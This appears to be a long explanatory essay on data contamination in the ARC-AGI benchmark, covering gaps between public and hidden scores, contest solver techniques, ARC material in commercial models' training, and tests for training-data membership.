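The best-known gap on version 2 comes from Poetiq, a start-up whose software directs other companies' language models. The model proposes a solution, usually as a program, and the software checks the result and prompts the model for corrections. On 20 November 2025, Poetiq announced preliminary results that seemed to put its system above the average human score of 60%. According to AIgazine, a news site, the system scored 61% on the public tasks and then 54% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize confirmed the semi-private score in December.

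The verified score was still a record, and well above the 31% that TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports for Gemini 3 Pro without Poetiq's software. But it was below the human average that the public score had appeared to exceed.

Was the 7-point drop a sign of contamination? If *m* is 95%, the formula gives

*c* = 7 ÷ (95 − 54) ≈ 17%.

However, the standard error of the gap is about 6.4 points, assuming independent draws, and an uncontaminated system would show a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. A 95% interval for the gap is about −5 to 19 points, which is consistent with memorising anywhere from none of the tasks to almost half. The two scores may also come from different configurations. AIgazine describes a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, while ARC Prize lists the verified system as built on Gemini 3 Pro.

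*The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) gives contamination as the likely reason language models do worse on hidden tasks. But version 1's public set is also easier, so even an uncontaminated model would score lower on the hidden tasks. Poetiq expected a drop on version 1 but thought version 2 would be less prone to one, because its public and hidden sets are more closely matched. It said it had never trained its system on version 2 tasks, but could not rule out that the underlying models had seen them.

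The 7-point gap is more than twice the 3 points that ARC Prize currently allows for version 2. ARC Prize still accepted the score, and its testing policy links to Poetiq's entry as an example submission. The policy does not date the tolerances, so ARC Prize may have introduced the 3-point limit after it accepted the score.

In late December, Poetiq reported 75% on the public tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The Decoder suggested that the system might also do much better on the semi-private set. If the gap stayed at 7 points, it would score 68% there, but sampling error alone could shift that estimate by more than 10 points either way. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, only 5 of the 22 entries have a score on a semi-private set. The other 17 have only a public score, which developers generally report themselves, so readers can't calculate a gap for them.

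### When the gap narrows

A small gap between public and hidden scores has so far been a good sign, but over a longer period it can be a bad one, because the hidden tasks may have leaked too. ARC Prize tracks the gap over time for this reason.

Suppose that the system in the first example has also memorised a share *h* of the hidden tasks. Its hidden score is now (1 − *h*)*g* + *hm*, and the gap becomes

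(*c* − *h*)(*m* − *g*).

Before any hidden tasks leak, the public score is 63.5% and the hidden score is 50%. If 20% of the hidden tasks leak, the hidden score rises to 59% and the gap falls from 13.5 points to 4.5. If 30% leak, both scores are 63.5% and the gap is zero. Matching scores therefore don't prove that a result is clean, because the hidden score can be as inflated as the public one. ARC Prize's private set would provide a better comparison, but sending it to a company's model would expose it in the same way.

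Ordinary progress also narrows the gap. Suppose that nothing has leaked from the hidden set and a new model has still memorised 30% of the public tasks, of which it solves 95%, but its accuracy on unseen tasks has risen from 50% to 90%. Its public score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 95 = 91.5%, only 1.5 points above its hidden score. Memorisation is as widespread as before, but it adds little to the public score because the model would have solved most of the memorised tasks anyway.

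In principle, dividing the gap by *m* − *g* corrects for this ceiling, and in this example it gives 30%. But the standard error of the gap is still about 3.7 points, and dividing that by the 5 points of remaining room gives an error of about 75 percentage points in *c*. The correction is useless at the scores the best models now reach. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on version 2 leaves about five semi-private tasks unsolved, so even a perfect public score would produce a gap of only 4.2 points. On version 3, GPT-6 Astra has reached 99.9% on the semi-private games in one configuration, according to ARC Prize, so the gap could be at most 0.1 points.

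*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination leaves most of a benchmark's remaining information in its hardest items. In version 2, those would be only a handful of tasks, far too few to tell a leak from an improvement. A more direct test would be for ARC Prize to write a new set of tasks, match it to the old semi-private set, and run the same model on both. A leak would make the old score higher than the new one, while a real improvement would carry over to the new tasks. The new set would have to be large, since another 120 tasks would leave the same sampling error as before.

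## How competition solvers exploit what the tasks have in common

A solver can do well on hidden tasks that haven't leaked if those tasks resemble the public ones closely enough. Each ARC task has its own rule, but all the rules use the same small set of concepts, and contestants have spent six years finding ways to exploit that similarity.

### Searching through hand-written operations

The first ARC contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The winner, icecuber, wrote a library of basic grid operations and a program that tried combinations of them. An operation in such a library might reflect a grid, crop it to its largest object or fill in an enclosed area.

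For each task, a program of this kind applies chains of operations to the demonstration inputs. When it finds a chain that turns each input into the correct output, it applies that chain to the test input and submits the result. It needs no training, and it can use its second attempt on another chain that fits.

With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of four steps and 10 billion of five, so the program can only try short ones, and the contents of the library largely decide which tasks it can solve. Suppose a task's rule is to delete the smallest object. If the library has an operation for that, the program needs one step. Otherwise it has to separate the objects, measure them, pick out the smallest and erase it, and a rule with two such parts can easily need a chain too long for the program to find.

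A programmer who has studied the public tasks knows which operations come up often and will write those into the solver's library. The solver still has to find the operations a new task needs, but the programmer has already done much of the abstraction, in the form of what Chollet calls priors.

For several years, most of the progress came from better libraries, according to Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 contest. The best single entry using brute-force search, by Agnis Liukis, solved 40% of the private tasks in version 1.

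Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute-force search. Fairly short programs could therefore solve about half of the private tasks, using operations that people had written without seeing those tasks. No single entry could have scored 49% without a reliable way to choose between the different programs' answers, but the pooled result is good evidence that people can learn a lot about the private tasks from the public ones. It also means that a score below about 50% on version 1 doesn't require a solver to form any abstraction that its programmer lacked.

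More computing power can also make up for a weaker search. Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method, in which GPT-4o writes candidate programs, could reach 85% on version 1 if it generated, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per task. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. They conclude that a score depends on both the method and the computing budget.

Search without a neural network can solve some version 2 tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a solver that evolves programs, favours those that compress the demonstrations best, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge to decide what to try. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger put this on a par with the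 top three contest scores of 2025, but those scores were on private tasks, whereas anyone writing pattern-matchers can look at the public tasks.

### Synthetic tasks and test-time training

ARC has only about a thousand public tasks, far too few to train a large neural network, so contestants who wanted to use one generated more tasks. An ordinary network also stops learning once its training ends, so it can't adapt to a new rule. Contestants dealt with this by resuming training on each new task.

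The easiest way to make more tasks is to rotate, reflect and recolour existing ones. Hodel's RE-ARC generates new examples of the version 1 training rules. To get new rules as well, the BARC project gave a language model some seed programs and had it write more programs that generate puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest entry with more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks, which its developers produced using symmetries, paths across the grid and cellular automata (patterns that develop as every cell follows a local rule).

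Test-time training takes place during the contest run, after the program has received the hidden tasks. Suppose a task has three demonstrations. The solver treats one as a test with a known answer and keeps the other two as demonstrations. Doing this with each demonstration in turn gives three practice tasks, and putting each of those in all eight orientations gives 24, before any recolouring. The solver adjusts the network's weights on these practice tasks, then has the network predict the output for the real test input. For the next task, it starts again from the original weights.

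The ARChitects won the 2024 contest this way, with 53.5% on the private tasks of version 1. Their program generates several candidate answers for each test input, then calculates the probability the network assigns to each one when the task is rotated or reflected. A correct answer should remain probable in every orientation, while a wrong one may be probable in only some.

Test-time training seems to have been essential for solvers that predict the output grid directly. Chollet and colleagues knew of none that had scored above 11% without it.

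On one account, test-time training differs from program search in what it combines and how. A search program combines a few generic operations in long chains, while test-time training combines the vast number of specialised patterns in a pretrained network in fairly simple ways. If that is right, the network depends heavily on having learned suitable patterns beforehand, which would explain why contestants put so much work into synthetic tasks. MindsAI, whose unpublished program had the highest score in 2024, also trained on the public evaluation tasks. This was harmless in the contest, which used private tasks, but it would make any score the program got on the public evaluation set worthless.

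The same approach won on version 2 in 2025, with a much lower score. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, trained a network with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 3.26 million samples, then trained it further on each hidden task. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks at 20 cents per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. The ARChitects' new network starts with a blank answer grid and repeatedly fills it in and revises it. They also replaced the network's usual way of encoding position with a two-dimensional one, so part of its ability to handle grids came from its designers.

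Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested whether training on still more synthetic tasks would help NVARC's model. They generated 12,000 rules and used them to make 95,993 tasks, applying unusually strict checks to both. They accepted a rule only if it behaved differently from every other rule on a fixed set of probe grids, and a task only if 12 shortcut methods all failed on it. These methods included copying the output of a demonstration and looking up colours in a table.

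Nguyen and Trinh started with 89,600 candidate programs, no two of which had the same code. Their checks found that about 39% duplicated the behaviour of another candidate, in most cases after a rotation or reflection. The size of a synthetic collection is therefore a poor guide to how many different rules it contains, especially when the total includes altered copies, as NVARC's 3.26 million samples do.

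Nguyen and Trinh then continued training NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of version 2. Training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%, and better use of the contest computer raised it further to 33.06%. A version trained on both the real tasks and the whole synthetic corpus scored 28.61%. Repeated runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the small differences mean little, but the synthetic tasks clearly brought no large benefit.

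Training on 12,000 carefully varied synthetic rules should have helped if practice gave the network a general ability to find rules. However, the synthetic tasks did not look much like real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% of those in the public evaluation set, and a typical synthetic input had twice as many cells. The most likely explanation is that the network benefits from tasks in the style of ARC's human designers, and that it had already practised so much that only real tasks added anything. That looks more like familiarity than general rule-finding, although one model with 4 billion parameters is a narrow basis for the conclusion.

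### Small networks that start from nothing

In 2025, several researchers got surprisingly good results with tiny networks that start with random weights and train only on ARC-style puzzles. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its successor, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM's core network has 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's. It keeps a current answer and a separate internal state, and updates both in up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. TRM also won first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

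Mithil Vakde got similar scores from a standard transformer with only four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. His design is the easiest to follow, and his *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* explains it in detail.

Vakde gives each task its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. The program writes each demonstration pair as one sequence, first the cells of the input grid and then those of the output, and adds the task's embedding to every item. The network learns to predict each cell from the ones before it. Since all the pairs in a task share one embedding, it is well suited to storing what they have in common, which is the rule.

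To answer a test question, the network generates an output from the test input and the task's embedding, without processing the demonstrations again. The program repeats the process on rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the input, reverses those changes in the answers, and submits the two answers that occur most often.

The first version of this solver solved 27.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 for about $2 of computing, including training. An improved version, which Vakde describes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

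A network of this type cannot answer a task it has not trained on, because a new task has no embedding. Vakde therefore trains the network on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations as well as the training tasks. HRM and TRM also train on the evaluation demonstrations.

### Is it leakage to train on the evaluation tasks?

Vakde rightly argues that training this way isn't cheating, since the answers stay hidden. It sounds like contamination by the usual definition because the training data include parts of the benchmark's test items. Those parts are the demonstrations, which exist for solvers to learn from, and the test inputs, but not the outputs the network has to predict. NVARC and the ARChitects also train on the demonstrations of hidden tasks, and a person learns the rule from them too. The demonstrations are part of the question, and a solver that ignored them could not do the task.

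A better objection is that Vakde's network trains on the whole set of tasks together, so the demonstrations of one evaluation task can help it with another. Someone solving one puzzle at a time has about three demonstrations to learn from. The 400 public evaluation tasks of version 1 contain roughly 1,200 demonstration pairs, each in up to 800 rotated, reflected and recoloured variants, for a total of nearly a million examples. The contest allows this, because a program receives all 240 hidden tasks of version 2 in a single run. But in Chollet's formula all these examples count as experience, and the score no longer measures how well a solver learns from three examples.

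Another objection is that the method only works because ARC uses a closed set of concepts. Vakde points out that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks also occurs in the training tasks, and counts this as an advantage of the benchmark because a solver needs few priors. A critic can count it as a weakness, because a network that trains only on a thousand or so puzzles, all made from the same concepts, never has to work out which of the many things it might know are relevant to a new problem. Outside a benchmark, that is often the hard part. This seems a good reason to doubt that the method would work elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the score is contaminated.

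Vakde argues that HRM and TRM encourage memorisation because they learn many embeddings per task, where his network learns one, so an embedding can store the details of a particular example. He estimates that TRM trains more than 300 million parameters in total, most of them in its embeddings. If so, the usual description of TRM as a network of 7 million parameters is misleading.

Real leakage is also easy to introduce by accident. The public training set of version 2 includes tasks from version 1, so a network trained on it and then tested on the public evaluation set of version 1 may have been trained on some of the answers. Vakde left the version 2 tasks out of his first solver's training data for version 1 and warns others about mixing the two.

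A more ordinary weakness of his scores is that they come from public tasks. He placed his first result on a chart of private scores, admitted that this was "shady", and bet that his solver would do better on the private tasks. That would be unusual, since most systems ARC Prize compared on version 1 in 2024 did worse on the hidden tasks. He also improved the solver from 27.5% to 44% on a public set, where a developer can check every change against the answers.

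### CompressARC, which trains on one task

Unlike solvers that exploit what the tasks have in common, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, cannot learn anything from other tasks. It has 76,000 parameters, starts each task with new random weights, and trains on that task alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, HRM and TRM as fitting a network to a task "using only examples of that task", but of the three, only CompressARC does this.

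CompressARC's training searches for the shortest description of the task. In the grey-cell puzzle, one description of the demonstrations would list the colour of every output cell. A shorter one would list the inputs and add the rule that the position of the grey cell determines the colour of its row. The shorter description also supplies the missing test output. CompressARC's training penalises the amount of information the network needs to reproduce the known grids, without writing out a rule like this one. The penalty pushes the network towards regularities that also apply to the unknown grid.

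| Solver | ARC tasks in training | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One at a time | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Many together | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | Many together | 45% | 8% |

About a fifth of the version 1 evaluation tasks are therefore solvable from their own grids, with no practice on other puzzles. The method still relies on prior knowledge. Liao and Gu built symmetry into the network, so rotating or recolouring a puzzle changes the answer in the same way. This hand-written prior suits ARC very well.

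The other two solvers get about 25 points more on version 1, far more than chance would produce with 400 tasks. Training on many tasks together is an obvious reason, but the networks also differ in design and size, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. On version 2, the differences amount to four or five tasks out of 120, which could easily be luck.

### The 2026 results

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the first two versions was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. Contestants largely closed the accuracy gap that year. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private tasks of version 2, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's score corresponds to 109.5 of the 120 tasks. Half points are possible because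 some tasks have two test inputs, and a solver that gets only one right earns half the credit.

The rise from 24.03% a year earlier did not come from a more powerful contest computer, because programs in both years had 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors to solve 240 tasks. Leaked answers are also unlikely to explain it, since the private tasks stay on Kaggle's machines.

Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress in general, but does not describe how Chen's program works. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) does not either. The score alone does not show how much the program learned and how much Chen built in by hand. The winning programs are open source, so anyone can investigate this by removing one component at a time and measuring how far the score falls.

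Nguyen and Trinh, who published their results in November 2026, did some of this with their own, weaker solvers. One used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It first scored 26.81% on the semi-private tasks under the contest's time limit. They trained the model further on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, but most of the improvement came from software they wrote around it.

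That software mainly manages time. The contest computer can generate about 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. The software therefore starts a long first attempt at every input before any second attempts. It also stops the model at a limit, although the answers the model gives then are rarely right. After each answer, the model writes a Python program for the task, and the software runs it on the demonstrations. A program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on the test input, but programs that passed this check usually gave correct second answers.

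With all these changes, the score rose to 44.03%, only slightly above the 42.36% that ARC Prize had measured for the unmodified model with no time limit. So the hand-built parts mostly recovered performance that would have been lost to the time limit. The open model already had the ability to solve the puzzles, and its original training may well have included ARC data.

For their best solver, Nguyen and Trinh also used the public tasks to help choose which parts of the model to remove, which in effect fitted it to ARC. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, consists largely of small subnetworks called experts, only a few of which are active for any one token. It took up so much of the contest computer's memory that little was left for working on several inputs at once, so they cut the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 296. They chose which to keep partly by recording which ones the model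 used on ARC training tasks, and also kept those it needed for writing programs.

This solver scored 56.67% using a tool that checks programs. That was the best result from a project that made 189 runs on the same 120 tasks, so it is probably somewhat too high. Chen's program beat it by about 35 points on the private set, and presumably had a stronger model, a different method or both.

Hand-written search may also raise a neural network's score, because the two tend to solve different tasks. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's solver and got 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the combination is better than either part. NVARC's solver had scored 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, and a later release reached 29.72%. The solver's scores vary by about 2 points from run to run, so part of the gain may be luck.

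The 2026 result that depends least on general pretraining came from a 76-million-parameter network that started from random weights. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. That is more than four times TRM's score on version 2, though its core network has about ten times as many parameters, and well above what NVARC's much larger model achieved in 2025. Because the network never trained on web pages, it can't have picked up ARC answers from the internet as a language model might. But its developers can still train it on any number of synthetic tasks, and a few million of those would provide plenty of practice.

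## How ARC data in a language model's training raises its score on unseen tasks

Contest winners publish their code, so anyone can check how much ARC data their networks trained on. Only the developer of a commercial language model knows this about its model. Such a model trains on a large part of the public internet, which can include ARC material. The developer can also deliberately add ARC tasks or similar puzzles to the training data.

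### How ARC material gets into training data

The public tasks of version 1 have been on GitHub with their answers for years, and the amount of other material about ARC keeps growing. Chollet and colleagues count 90 papers submitted to the 2025 contest alone. In December 2024, ARC Prize released o3-preview's attempts from its high-compute test and asked the public to analyse them. A new model can therefore learn from both people's and earlier models' work on ARC.

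Developers try to filter benchmark questions out of their training text, with limited success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one filter that drops any document containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and another that drops a document if more than 40% of its 20-token sequences overlap with a benchmark. A plain copy of the ARC files would probably trigger these filters, but a rotated or recoloured copy might not, because its digits would be different or in a different order. An essay on how to solve ARC puzzles would pass easily.

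Anthropic found that the filtering had missed some material for AIME, a school mathematics contest, including rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by other models. On one question, which asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model's working led to 27903/32768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer, which it had evidently memorised.

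Reinforcement learning is a more powerful way to use ARC material. The model attempts a task many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and software checks the final grid against the correct one. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct grids. This works best with plenty of problems whose answers a computer can check, and programs that generate new ARC tasks can supply them. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably master any field that their training covers well and that provides checkable feedback.

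### The 300 tasks in o3-preview's training

When ARC Prize announced o3-preview's scores in December 2024, it labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without the ARC data, so it could not tell how much that data had raised the scores.

OpenAI employees disputed that they had fine-tuned the model for ARC. They said that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that OpenAI had done no further ARC training on the finished model. They didn't say whether o3-preview was trained only on the text of the 300 tasks or also through reinforcement learning on them, which could make a big difference. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI could have trained the model on hundreds of thousands of marked attempts at the same 300 puzzles.

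Critics thought the training changed what the score meant. Melanie Mitchell, who later co-wrote *PotARCin*, had valued ARC because solvers were supposed to need little or no training on such puzzles. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she wondered whether o3 would do as well without that training. She had the same reservation about the 2024 contest winners, which relied on much larger collections of ARC-like tasks.

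Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that OpenAI's launch video could lead viewers to think the model had taken the test without prior practice, as a person would. He accepted that the test had been run according to its rules. He wanted a score for the model without the ARC training, and he reports that Chollet publicly agreed this would have been the best thing to present.

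The post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that OpenAI would have published the score of a model not trained on ARC data if it had been as good, so most of o3-preview's performance probably came from that data. This inference is weak because OpenAI may not have had such a model to test. Its employees' comments suggest that it mixed the 300 tasks into o3's main training. If so, it would have had to repeat some or all of that training to make an otherwise identical model without them.

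Commenters on the post replied that the public training set exists for training, and that OpenAI hadn't even used all of it. Chollet said much the same. One commenter added that an earlier champion had trained only on ARC and kept training during the test, and nobody had complained. The post's author withdrew the accusation of cheating but still thought it misleading to compare o3-preview with models that hadn't been trained on the public set.

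The two sides had different tests in mind. Under the official rules, ARC measures how well a system solves new tasks after studying the public ones. But many people who read the leaderboard want to know how well a general model solves a kind of puzzle it hasn't practised. The o3-preview score is valid under the rules, but it doesn't measure that ability.

### The released version of o3

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of o3 that it said it had not trained directly on ARC. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the semi-private tasks of version 1. The cheaper of the two o3-preview runs had scored 75.7%. The released model returned no answer on seven tasks at medium effort, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%.

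The remaining difference is not a reliable measure of how much the ARC data helped, because the released o3 was a different model. It could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it could not use as much computing power on each answer. ARC Prize also thought the released model had probably picked up some ARC material indirectly.

At high effort, the released model might have come closer to o3-preview's score, but it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got about 30 of those (82%) right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. Marcus was right that o3-preview's result "doesn't readily replicate", but that is little evidence of what the ARC training did, because nobody had repeated the test on the same model.

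### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of version 1. It corrected this in a note dated 24 November 2025, explaining that it had combined the public training and test sets and split them into new training and test sets. Anthropic also replaced a chart of the model's scores on the original public test set with one showing its scores on the semi-private set. The old chart presumably included some tasks the model had trained on.

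Anthropic says that it did not train Claude Opus 4.5 specifically for version 2, but other training could still have raised the model's score. Versions 1 and 2 share a format and many basic concepts, so training on version 1 tasks is also practice for version 2. The training data also included web pages up to May 2025, about two months after ARC Prize published the first version 2 tasks.

Anthropic made the same disclosure in early 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, which it trained on the public data for version 1 but not specifically for version 2.

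| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reasoning limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 37.6% | 64,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 69.2% | 120,000 tokens |

Anthropic describes the ARC training of both models in almost the same words, so that training doesn't obviously explain a rise of 32 points on version 2. The newer model could reason for longer, and it may have been better at reasoning. But Anthropic does not say in these passages how many times either model practised each task, or whether that practice used reinforcement learning, so the newer model may have practised far more on the same puzzles.

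### Gemini's knowledge of the colours

Sometimes a model's reasoning contains information about ARC that was not in its prompt. In December 2025, ARC Prize published an example from its tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for these digits when it displays a grid to people.

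Chollet and colleagues repeated the example in their January 2026 report as strong evidence that the model's training contained plenty of ARC data. The evidence is good, because nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta. If the model had picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits. The code also doesn't come from the usual numbering of colours in computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code and recognised the puzzles from their layout.

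But the example does not show that Gemini recalled answers. The colour code is the same for every task, and a model could learn it from papers, blog posts or drawing software that contain few solutions. In the AIME case, the model gave a correct answer that contradicted its working, but Chollet and colleagues report nothing like that for Gemini.

Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved a public version 1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Such a short solution might make a reader suspect that the model remembered the answer, but the task could also have been easy for it. Chollet and colleagues mention the numbers only to show how much longer the more intensive mode reasons.

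A single excerpt can't show how often the model used ARC's colours in its reasoning, or whether this raised its score. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols is a better way to investigate the effect on the score.

### Better scores on new tasks, with no gap

Knowledge-dependent overfitting raises a model's score on new tasks, unlike ordinary overfitting, which makes the model do badly on them. Chollet and colleagues say it can happen when a model has trained on a lot of public material and the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones, for instance because both come from the same distribution. The model's score on the hidden tasks then overstates how well it would handle other kinds of problems.

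Training on public ARC tasks could raise a model's score on unseen ones by teaching it which rules to try first. Suppose a puzzle designer could use any of 10,000 rules, and a model has time to try 1,000 of them before it answers. If it tries them in random order, it will find the right rule on 10% of tasks. Now suppose ARC's designers take all their rules from a group of 2,000, and the model learns this from the public tasks. If it tries those rules first, it will find the right one on 50% of tasks.

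The practised model's score has risen from 10% to 50% on both public and hidden tasks, with no leaked answers. Because the two scores are equal before and after practice, comparing them would not reveal its effect. On a new benchmark built from the other 8,000 rules, the practised model uses all its time trying familiar rules and solves nothing, while an unpractised model that tries rules at random still solves 10%. Real models are less rigid than this, but they also have to try some ideas before others.

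Comparing o3-preview's scores on public and semi-private tasks can't show how much it gained from the 300 ARC training tasks in its training data, because those tasks belonged to neither set and could have raised both scores equally. ARC Prize measured 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones in the cheaper run, and 91.5% and 87.5% in the more expensive one. The gaps of 7 and 4 points are unremarkable, since the public evaluation tasks in version 1 are easier for most systems.

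In November 2025, ARC Prize wrote that it used hidden tasks so that scores would reflect generalisation and not overfitting to public tasks. The next month, it wrote that models were now overfitting to versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark despite the hidden tasks.

Exposure to ARC tasks is not enough by itself to raise a model's score on unseen ones. GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks, yet it scored only 5% on the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues think ARC data now raises scores on unseen tasks because newer reasoning models are better at adapting what they know to tasks somewhat different from those they trained on. In his December 2024 analysis of o3, Chollet compared a language model to a store of small programs. He argued that older models could only fetch one program and apply it, while o3 could combine several into a new one. On this view, training on ARC would add useful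 programs to the store, but a model that couldn't combine them would gain little.

The effect of ARC training data can depend on the model, which makes it hard to divide a score into a part due to practice and a part due to reasoning. Suppose that adding ARC data to training leaves an older model's score at 5% but raises a reasoning model's score from 50% to 75%. Any estimate of the effect then applies only to the model it was measured on.

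### Is this just ordinary learning?

One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that people also need practice or instruction before they can do most valuable work, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Another noted that human test-takers remember earlier puzzles, so they also learn during the test.

These replies justify treating the score as a measure of skill, but Chollet's formula also accounts for the practice needed to reach that score. The untrained members of the public who solved version 2 tasks had a lifetime of other experience, but they learned this kind of puzzle in a single session. A model that needs a thousand tasks and many variants to reach the same score has learned much less efficiently.

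According to the LessWrong post, people at OpenAI arranged for o3 to train on ARC puzzles, and the model didn't decide to practise them itself. Many jobs regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and a model that needs someone to prepare it for each new kind will be much less useful in those jobs than its ARC score suggests. Chollet and colleagues describe collecting the knowledge and building the automatic checks for a new field as expensive, specialised work.

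The objection would be much weaker if a model needed only a little practice. If o3-preview was trained on 300 solved tasks in a single pass and then scored 75.7% on new ones, it learned quickly. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI used those tasks, so they can't tell whether the result shows efficient learning or very thorough preparation.

### How to measure the effect

The cleanest way to measure how much ARC material helps would be to train the same model twice, once with the material and once without it, and compare the two on hidden tasks. For a leading model, that would mean repeating a very expensive training run. Removing all the material would also mean filtering out rotated grids, discussions of ARC and synthetic puzzles, which is much harder than removing exact copies.

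Even then, 120 hidden tasks would give only a rough answer. Suppose the two models get different results on 24 of the tasks. If the ARC material made no difference, each model would be equally likely to win any of those 24, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of

√24 ÷ 120 ≈ 4 points.

The effect would have to be about 8 points before the experimenters could be reasonably confident that it was not chance.

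A method that takes less compute is to train an existing model on more ARC data and measure how much its score improves, as Nguyen and Trinh did with NVARC's model. The score rose by less than 3 points, but the model had already trained on a great deal of ARC data, so the gain shows only the effect of adding a little more. The first few hundred tasks may well raise a model's score far more.

Researchers can also compare a model's improvement on ARC with its improvement on a less familiar test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an informal comparison from 2026 that used the interactive games of ARC version 3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on these games, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and it roughly tied with two other models.

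In one Witness game that used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on genre-specific data, but said it was impossible to tell from Witness what data Anthropic had used. Anthropic has not explained the gain, though The Decoder suggests reinforcement learning on similar puzzles as a plausible cause.

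The Decoder supports this suggestion by noting that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of version 3 became public. But in August 2025, ARC Prize published lessons from the first 30 days of a preview of version 3. Developers therefore knew roughly what to expect about a year before Opus 5 came out, which weakens the contrast with earlier models.

Greg Kamradt, who helped create version 3, replied that the Witness results did not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC games despite scoring far lower overall, so one bad result on Witness could be an isolated failure. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but much less than on ARC.

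A smaller gain on Witness could mean that Anthropic trained the model on games like ARC's, or that Witness is harder to improve on. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how much a model normally gains on Witness when it improves on ARC without such training. Measuring that would require several models whose developers had disclosed their training data in detail.

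## Tests for whether a benchmark item was in the training data

Few developers publish their models' training data, so researchers have devised membership inference tests, which try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. On ARC, such a test could reveal that a model had trained on a public task and its answer, but not how much it had trained on other puzzles of the same kind.

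### Searching the training text

Anyone who has the training data can simply search it. The usual method breaks a benchmark item into every run of, say, 13 consecutive tokens and calculates

overlap = runs that also occur in the training data ÷ all runs in the item.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to find texts absent from the training data of OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. It counted a text as unseen only if its overlap was below 20%, whereas an earlier collection had allowed up to 80%.

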